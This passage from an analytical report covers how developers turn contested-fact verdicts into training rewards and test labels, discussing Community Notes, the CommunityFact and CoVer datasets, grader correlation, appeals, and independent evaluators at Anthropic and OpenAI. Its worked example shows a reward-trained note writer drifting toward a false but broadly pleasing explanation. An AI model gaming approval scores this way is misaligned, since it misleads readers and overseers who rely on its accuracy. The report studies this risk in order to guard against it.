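In an invented example based on the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count, half of the contributors are at +0.8 on the viewpoint line and tend to believe the claim, and the other half are at −0.8 and tend to reject it. Because the groups are the same size, the viewpoint terms cancel out, so a draft's score is roughly its average predicted rating minus μ, which is 0.10. This calculation ignores the penalty on large values.

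| Draft note | Accurate? | Predicted rating at +0.8 | Predicted rating at −0.8 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the claim false and links to the county's results | Yes | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Explains that the news feed updated the totals in two stages | Yes | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Says that county staff mistyped a figure and then corrected it | No | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Training would move the model from the first draft towards the second, which is better because its explanation is more informative. But it would then move the model towards the third, whose story about a typing error might please everyone because it tells one side that something did go wrong and still says the final totals are right. The calculation includes no check on whether anyone mistyped a figure.

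Li and colleagues themselves warned that models trained to maximise helpfulness scores could become very good at writing persuasive notes that seem neutral but are inaccurate, and that more capable models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also feared that the notes would converge on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggested rewarding drafts for originality as well as predicted approval, though originality would not make a note more accurate.

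Their main remedy for inaccurate notes is to help the raters. One AI model would look for misused sources and evidence against a note, another would defend the note, and the rater would decide between them. In the Los Angeles example, the first model could point out that the county had reported no typing error. This should work well when a document can settle the matter. It would help less with the minimum wage, where both models could cite respectable studies and a volunteer rater would have to choose between statistical methods.

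X has since deployed something similar to the proposal. According to Miller and colleagues, the company trained a custom version of Grok to write notes people will find helpful, based on what people had found helpful before. The model that rejects drafts was trained to predict whether a note will be rated Helpful. Miller and colleagues don't specify the reward used to train the custom Grok, so it may not be maximising the predicted note score that Li and colleagues proposed.

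They evaluate the Community Writer by its speed, its share of Helpful notes and its use of raters' time, but not by its accuracy. For accuracy they cite the study in which doctors and scientists approved 97% of vaccine notes, but those notes dated from 2022 and 2023, before X admitted AI writers. X's software shows no sign yet of having become unusually persuasive, since only about 9% of its notes are rated Helpful. But a persuasive false note would also be rated Helpful, so the ratings could not reveal the problem. X could measure accuracy by asking outside experts to check a random sample of the displayed notes, as the vaccine study did.

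### Models trained on the same sources

An AI grader may share the mistakes of the model it grades. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A grader that independently misses one false claim in ten would pass ten of them. A second grader that learned from the same web pages as the model and shares 60 of its false beliefs would pass those 60, plus four of the remaining 40. The first grader would report that 9% of the claims were false, and the second would report under 4%. A test on a random selection of claims could miss the problem, because the second grader would still be right about most of them.

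Using several graders helps less than it seems to. Kohli found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Graders from different companies are better than copies of one model, but the companies train their models on many of the same websites.

The same few sources recur at every stage of AI fact-checking. Li and Bakker found that 7.7% of their AI writer's notes cited Reuters, 7.2% cited Wikipedia and 3.9% cited the fact-checking site Snopes. If Wikipedia contains an error, a model may learn it in training, find it in a search and cite it in a note. A grader that learned from Wikipedia may then mark the note correct. Each check looks like independent confirmation, although they all depend on the same article.

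AI verdicts also feed back into human work. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited Grok. Some contributors may only have been pointing readers to evidence Grok had found, but a developer who trained a model on those notes as examples of human judgement would partly be training it on Grok's judgement.

To avoid repeating the model's errors, a grader needs evidence from outside the model's usual sources. A developer could give it original documents, such as a county's vote totals, and have people check some of the claims that all the graders agree on. Developers usually send people only the claims that graders disagree on, which saves money but misses any error that all the graders share.

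### When the model knows more than its judge

Evans and colleagues wanted evaluators to know at least as much about a subject as the system they judge. As models improve, fewer people meet that condition. If a human or AI grader believes a true answer is false, the grader will mark it down, and training on those marks will teach the model to repeat the mistake.

Agreement with people also becomes a misleading measure of accuracy. Suppose human checkers are right about 90% of a set of true-or-false claims. A model that is right about 97%, with independent errors, would agree with them on 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 87.6% of the claims. A model that made the same mistakes as the people would be right about only 90% but agree with them every time. A developer who chose the grader with the highest agreement would pick the less accurate model. The 75.7% agreement in the English biographies may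 also be misleading, because the model may have been right in some of the disagreements.

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using a proof checker, a program that reads proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. It accepts a line only if the line follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier lines by fixed rules, and it rejects the whole proof if one step fails. Good style and a confident tone therefore don't affect the result. Checking requires no mathematical insight, because it is far easier to check a step than to think of it. In 2026, AI models proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof checkers confirmed several of them.

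People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone defined "prime number" incorrectly, the checker could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But checking the statement is much less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument, and a mathematician who could never have found the proof can often do it.

Most contested facts have no such checker, because people disagree about what the evidence shows and not only about whether the reasoning is valid. Computers can still settle parts of a dispute by adding up a county's votes, confirming that a quotation appears in its source, or rerunning a study's calculations on its data. For example, a program could confirm that the calculations in both the Clemens and Dube analyses of California's fast-food wage increase are correct, but economists would still have to decide which method better estimates what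 would have happened without the increase.

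## Turning verdicts into training signals and test answers

Few contested facts can be checked mechanically, as a formal proof can, so developers have to test and train models on verdicts that are sometimes wrong. An arbiter's mistakes therefore affect which model scores best and what the next one learns.

### What a wrong answer key does to a score

Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, *e* the share on which the answer key is wrong, and *m* the chance that a wrong answer from the model matches a wrong key. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's mistakes, the model can earn a point in two ways. It can be right where the key is right, or it can make the same mistake as the key. Its measured score is

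*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*em*.

With a key that is wrong on 10% of questions and *m* at 0.5, a model that is 96% accurate scores 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 86.6%. A model that is 92% accurate scores 83.2%. Both look worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3.4, but the better model still comes first. A developer who has audited the key can even work backwards, because

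*a* = (score − *em*) / (1 − *e* − *em*),

which turns 86.6% back into 96%.

All of this fails if the model has learned the key's mistakes, perhaps because it trained on the same web pages that the key's writers consulted. A model that matches this key exactly, mistakes included, scores 100%, while a perfectly accurate model scores 90%. Even a model that is right on only 96% of the correctly keyed questions overtakes the perfect one once it copies more than 36% of the wrong answers. Developers should therefore be suspicious of high scores, since a score of 96% on this test would mean that the model had matched at least 60% of the wrong answers.

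Training on the same answer key is worse than testing on it. A perfectly accurate model would miss a tenth of the available reward and could get that tenth only by learning to give false answers.

### Scattered and consistent mistakes

Language models learn some kinds of mistakes more readily than others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the experiment and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

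Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones the error-making program could have produced. A model that reproduced what it had seen would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it had partly filtered the errors out. With the consistent false rule it scored 48.8%, showing no preference for the truth. In a related test, when solutions using the false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

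These models were tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial ones. The models filtered out random errors only modestly, and the smaller ones did not do so on the main data set. One consistent false rule, designed differently from the others, did lose ground to the truth. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier explanation, that models prefer whichever answers are easier to compress, after it failed further tests.

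Still, the results suggest that a developer should look at the pattern of an arbiter's errors as well as their number. A tired fact-checker's errors are scattered across subjects, and a model may partly average them out. A captured agency makes the same error every time a subject comes up, which the model can learn as a rule. An arbiter with a 5% error rate could therefore do less damage, if its errors are scattered, than one with a 2% rate whose errors all favour one party.

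### What a model learns from a split panel

A developer might hope to avoid wrong labels by training on every panel member's verdict instead of only the majority's. Imagine that 70% of a panel of economists call a claim true and 30% call it false. Training shows the model one economist's verdict at a time, as 1 for true and 0 for false. The model gives a probability, *q*, and the penalty is the square of the difference between *q* and the verdict. The average penalty is

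0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*².

This is about 0.27 at *q* = 0.95 and 0.25 at *q* = 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.21, when *q* = 0.7, so training pushes the model to answer 70%.

Squared error is a good way to teach a model honest probabilities about whatever determines its score, which here is what a randomly chosen economist will say. The chance that the claim is true can be very different. Suppose ten economists vote seven to three that the claim is true, each is independently right 60% of the time, and the claim was as likely as not to be true beforehand. The chance that it is true is then 1.5⁴ / (1.5⁴ + 1), or about 84%. If the claim is of a kind that misleads experts, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the same vote implies about 16%. A model trained on the votes would answer 70% in both cases.

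The error could be much larger with raters who have taken sides. Contributors to Community Notes deadlocked over the Los Angeles vote count, so a model trained on their individual verdicts might estimate the chance of fraud in the count at close to 50%, even though the county had published the results.

The split is still worth knowing if the model describes it correctly. "Seven in ten economists on the panel agreed" is true whichever side is right, but "there is a 70% chance" is a claim about the world that nobody on the panel made. When later events will settle a claim, a developer can avoid the problem by waiting and scoring the model against the outcome, though no such outcome will settle the dispute over the minimum wage.

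### Dropping, deciding or keeping the dispute

Developers have three common ways to treat a claim on which the arbiters disagree.

| Treatment | What training teaches about a claim split 70 to 30 | What a test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | Nothing | Accuracy on claims that people agree about |
| Keep the majority label | That the claim is true, with near certainty | Whether the model sides with the majority |
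| Keep the spread of opinion | To answer 70% | Whether the model knows how opinion divides |

Dropping disputed claims keeps the labels clean but makes models look better than they are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are disputed, and a model is right on 95% of the agreed claims and 60% of the disputed ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 88%, but it would score 95% on a test without the disputed claims. If those claims were also dropped from training, the model would get no practice on the claims it handles worst.

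Keeping the majority label hides the errors instead. If the majority is right on three-quarters of the disputed claims, 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, all of them on disputed claims. The error rate is only 5% overall but 25% on the disputed claims. Majority labels make most sense when the raters in the minority were careless, for example if they clicked without reading.

Keeping the full distribution of votes suits disputes in which informed people disagree, but a 70–30 split looks the same whether it comes from difficult evidence, party loyalty or an ambiguous sentence. The label is much more useful if the developer also records who voted and the reasons they gave. Collecting this information costs more, and most existing data sets have only the votes.

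### What CommunityFact leaves out

Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) built the *CommunityFact* test using only claims on which people agreed. They started with Community Notes that contributors wrote on X in 2025 and that X still classed as Helpful in March 2026, a delay of about three months that gave ratings time to settle. They removed notes about pictures and videos, kept the five most common languages and selected notes about politics and finance. An AI model, GPT-5.5, then split each post and its note into claims that a reader could check without seeing either. Claims in the post that the note refuted were labelled "false", and claims that the note supported were labelled "true". The result was 15,992 claims, 6,022 of them labelled false.

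The claims are recent, each has a date, and researchers can rerun the software on newer notes, which makes it harder for a model to score well by remembering an old test. Singh and colleagues found that web search helped far more than extra reasoning. On their main score, which gives equal weight to true and false claims, Grok 4.3 rose from 53.9 to 71.6 when it reasoned at length and to 83.8 when it searched the web.

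But a claim could enter the test only if raters who usually disagree had approved a note about it. X publishes fewer than one note in ten, and the rate for notes on US elections is below average. A version of the test built from 2026 notes would contain nothing from the 60 notes on the Los Angeles vote count. The test also leaves out claims that depend on a picture and posts that their authors deleted, as people often do after a note appears. A model could therefore score well on *CommunityFact* and do badly on the political disputes for which a developer most needs a ruling.

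When the team independently judged a sample of these agreed claims, its verdicts matched the labels 90.3% of the time. The other 9.7% is close to the 10% error rate in the example above, though some of the team's own verdicts may have been wrong. Singh and colleagues identify three recurring causes of disagreement. Sometimes GPT-5.5 changed a claim slightly while extracting it, for example from "the highest" to "among the highest". Some notes addressed the background to a claim instead of the claim itself. Others concerned matters such as the status of Kashmir, where the note and an independent judge could reasonably frame the same facts differently.

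Singh and colleagues also suggest using the notes to train a model that recommends sources. They found that chatbots with web search tend to consult different sources from the ones contributors cite, and that steering them towards the contributors' links improved their scores. Part of the improvement is circular, because the labels come from notes that rest on those same links. But using a crowd's verdicts to teach a model which sources to consult is safer than using them to teach it what to conclude, since the model can still find that a source doesn't support the note.

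### Checking claims when the evidence conflicts

In *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of dispute that *CommunityFact* leaves out. They searched over two million community notes and built a data set of 33,686 posts that some contributors had called misleading and others had defended. They also developed a method for deciding who was right.

In this method, a language model labels each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. It also gives each piece four scores between 0 and 1: how directly it addresses the claim, how well details such as dates and names match, how reliable its source seems and how much factual content it has. The program averages the four scores, adds up the averages on each side and picks the side with the larger total. A tie counts against the claim. Two further checks can overturn a ruling in the claim's favour, for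 instance if the supporting evidence merely repeats a rumour.

Looking at each item separately should help when a false story has spread widely and most of the pages about it are copies. It works less well when good studies conflict. Consider the claim that California's $20 wage reduced fast-food employment, with invented marks:

| Evidence | Side | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens study | Supports | 0.90 |
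| Berkeley working paper | Refutes | 0.85 |
| Governor's announcement | Refutes | 0.30 |

The totals are 0.90 for the claim and 1.15 against, so the program would call the claim refuted. The governor's announcement decides the result, even though it has a low mark and adds no evidence beyond the Berkeley paper it relies on. The program can also return only two verdicts, and neither means that economists disagree.

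Zhang and colleagues report that the method was right on 86.0% of the conflicting posts. However, 27,445 of the 33,686 posts have the label "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would be right 81.5% of the time. The method's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on each of the two labels, was 64.5%, while such a program would get 50%. If the test posts had the same mix of labels as the whole data set, the method must have recognised about 99% of the refuted posts but only 30% of the supported ones. A developer who used it to filter training text would delete many accurate posts that somebody had disputed.

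The data set also leaves out the hardest conflicts. A post counts as refuted if a note calling it misleading reached Helpful status, and as supported only if raters rejected every such note and most contributors had defended the post. If the raters deadlocked, the post meets neither condition and is left out. In a second task, choosing the better of several notes, Zhang and colleagues treat a missing verdict as a negative one, because the model is supposed to rank a note without a verdict below a Helpful note. The largest group of conflicts, a third of the total, was about whether the post needed a note, which isn't a dispute about facts.

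### Sending disputes to different arbiters

Since each arbiter fails on different claims, a developer could combine several. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers whose organisations operate in 41 countries, and many favoured a combination. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and many of the others agreed. They would let volunteers handle claims that need no expertise, such as an old photograph presented as new, and keep complex, highly contested or dangerous claims for professionals. Some already monitor the notes to see which claims are spreading.

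Bozkurt and colleagues turned these views into a proposal. AI software would decide which route each user-flagged post takes. Volunteers would write notes on the simpler claims with help from AI, and could refer a claim to fact-checkers if it proved too hard. Some of the interviewees also thought AI could combine conflicting notes into one balanced overview, giving readers some context where they now get none. In a small experiment that the paper cites, people rated such combined notes more helpful than the best existing note.

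The fact-checkers have an obvious interest in an arrangement that keeps them employed, and the paper also calls on platforms to fund them. All 29 belonged to member organisations of the International Fact-Checking Network, and they gave interviews between May and September 2025, before AI accounts wrote most of the visible notes. Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole. But research on X's data supports their main complaint, that notes are slow and often missing on polarising subjects.

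The weak point is sorting the hard claims from the easy ones. Suppose a collection has 100 hard claims, and experts are right on 90% of them while a crowd is right on 50%. If the software spots 80 of the hard claims, the experts get 72 right and the crowd gets 10 of the remaining 20, for a total of 82. If it spots only 40, the total falls to 66. The claims it misses get a confident crowd verdict, and nothing in the data shows that an expert should have seen them.

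A developer could also sort claims by the reason people disagree. An editor would rewrite ambiguous claims, officials with the records would answer questions about a vote count, and economists would report how divided they are on the minimum wage. Sorting would then matter even more, because it would determine who judges each claim. If the software sent the claim that vaccines cause autism to a panel meant for open questions, the model might learn to present a settled matter as a debate. A developer could find some of these mistakes by sending a random sample of claims to two arbiters and investigating any claims on which they disagree.

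### Audits, expiry dates and appeals

Experts can't review every verdict a crowd produces, but they can check a sample. If they examined 200 displayed notes chosen at random and found six wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 6%. Spending half an hour on each note would cost about $10,000 at the rate GPQA paid its experts, about $100 an hour. The experts would also need to sample notes that the crowd had rejected or left without a verdict, to find accurate notes that were never displayed. They should judge all the notes without knowing the crowd's verdict, since people who see an answer first tend to adjust their own towards it.

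Verdicts also need expiry dates. If new evidence overturns 5% of one kind of verdict each year, about 14% will be out of date after three years (1 − 0.95³). A verdict on breaking news might expire within a day, and one on the employment effects of a new law after a year or two. Expiry should trigger a review rather than an automatic change, because otherwise a captured arbiter could remove an unwelcome finding by letting it lapse.

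Expiry dates work well for tests, where a developer can delete an old question, and for chatbots that look up verdicts when they answer. They are much less useful once a model has learned a verdict in training, because the developer can't easily find and remove it. This gives developers a good reason to keep short-lived verdicts out of training and let the model search for them.

Appeals can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose a political party appeals against all 200 verdicts that hurt it, of which ten are wrong. An appeals body that decides 90% of cases correctly would overturn nine of the wrong verdicts and 19 of the 190 right ones. The collection would then contain 20 errors instead of ten, and 19 of them would favour the party. Requiring new evidence for an appeal would screen out many weak cases. The body could also review some verdicts that nobody has challenged, since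 the people harmed by a false claim may not know about it or have a lawyer.

Whoever hears an appeal should not have made the original ruling. Meta's fact-checkers judged appeals against their own ratings, while its Community Notes system sends a disputed note to new raters, who see no evidence from the person appealing. An AI developer could combine the strengths of both by using new judges who read the evidence and publish their reasons. If the appeal succeeded, the developer would correct the label, regrade any test that had used it, and list the change for the next round of training.

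### Terms of independence

An outside arbiter needs protection from the developer that uses it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside safety evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators assess the dangers of models rather than contested facts, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment. But like an outside arbiter, they depend on the company they judge for information and sometimes for money.

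Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over what the team publishes.

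Anthropic can still remove non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers could therefore see how much they were taking on trust, but they couldn't check the evidence itself.

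METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is better evidence of independence than a promise in a contract. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

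OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. It can ask for more access, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay for a team of six, who can also publicly explain the limits on their work.

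Funding is a harder problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

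| Issue | Terms for safety evaluators | Terms an arbiter of facts would need |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Anthropic pays Accenture; Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI | A fund that several developers pay into |
| Staff | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | No screening for political or scientific opinions |
| Publication | Companies can redact non-public information | Full publication of verdicts and reasons |
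| Hidden systems | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses | Freedom to report on graders and filters that users never see |
| Disagreements | Go to OpenAI's executives, then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | A body outside the company |

An arbiter of facts could reasonably demand more openness than a safety evaluator gets. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability may help criminals or competitors, but an economist's reasons for doubting a wage study contain no trade secrets. A developer has a case for secrecy only when the arbiter checks how it has used the verdicts, because that means looking at its training data and rewards. For those checks, a sensible minimum would be to give the arbiter the same right METR has to disclose that a company has withheld important evidence.

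Delaying publication is also harder to justify for factual errors than for security flaws. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if a chatbot is giving voters the wrong election date, the public needs the correction at once. Advance notice would also let a developer fix the answers cited in a report without fixing their cause.

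None of the published terms gives these evaluators the power to make a company change a model. An arbiter of facts would probably lack that power too, but a developer could promise to adopt each verdict by a set date or publish its reasons for refusing. The arbiter would also need a multi-year contract that the developer can't end early. Meta promised not to change its fact-checkers' ratings, but it could still shut down their American programme, and did so within about three months of announcing the decision.
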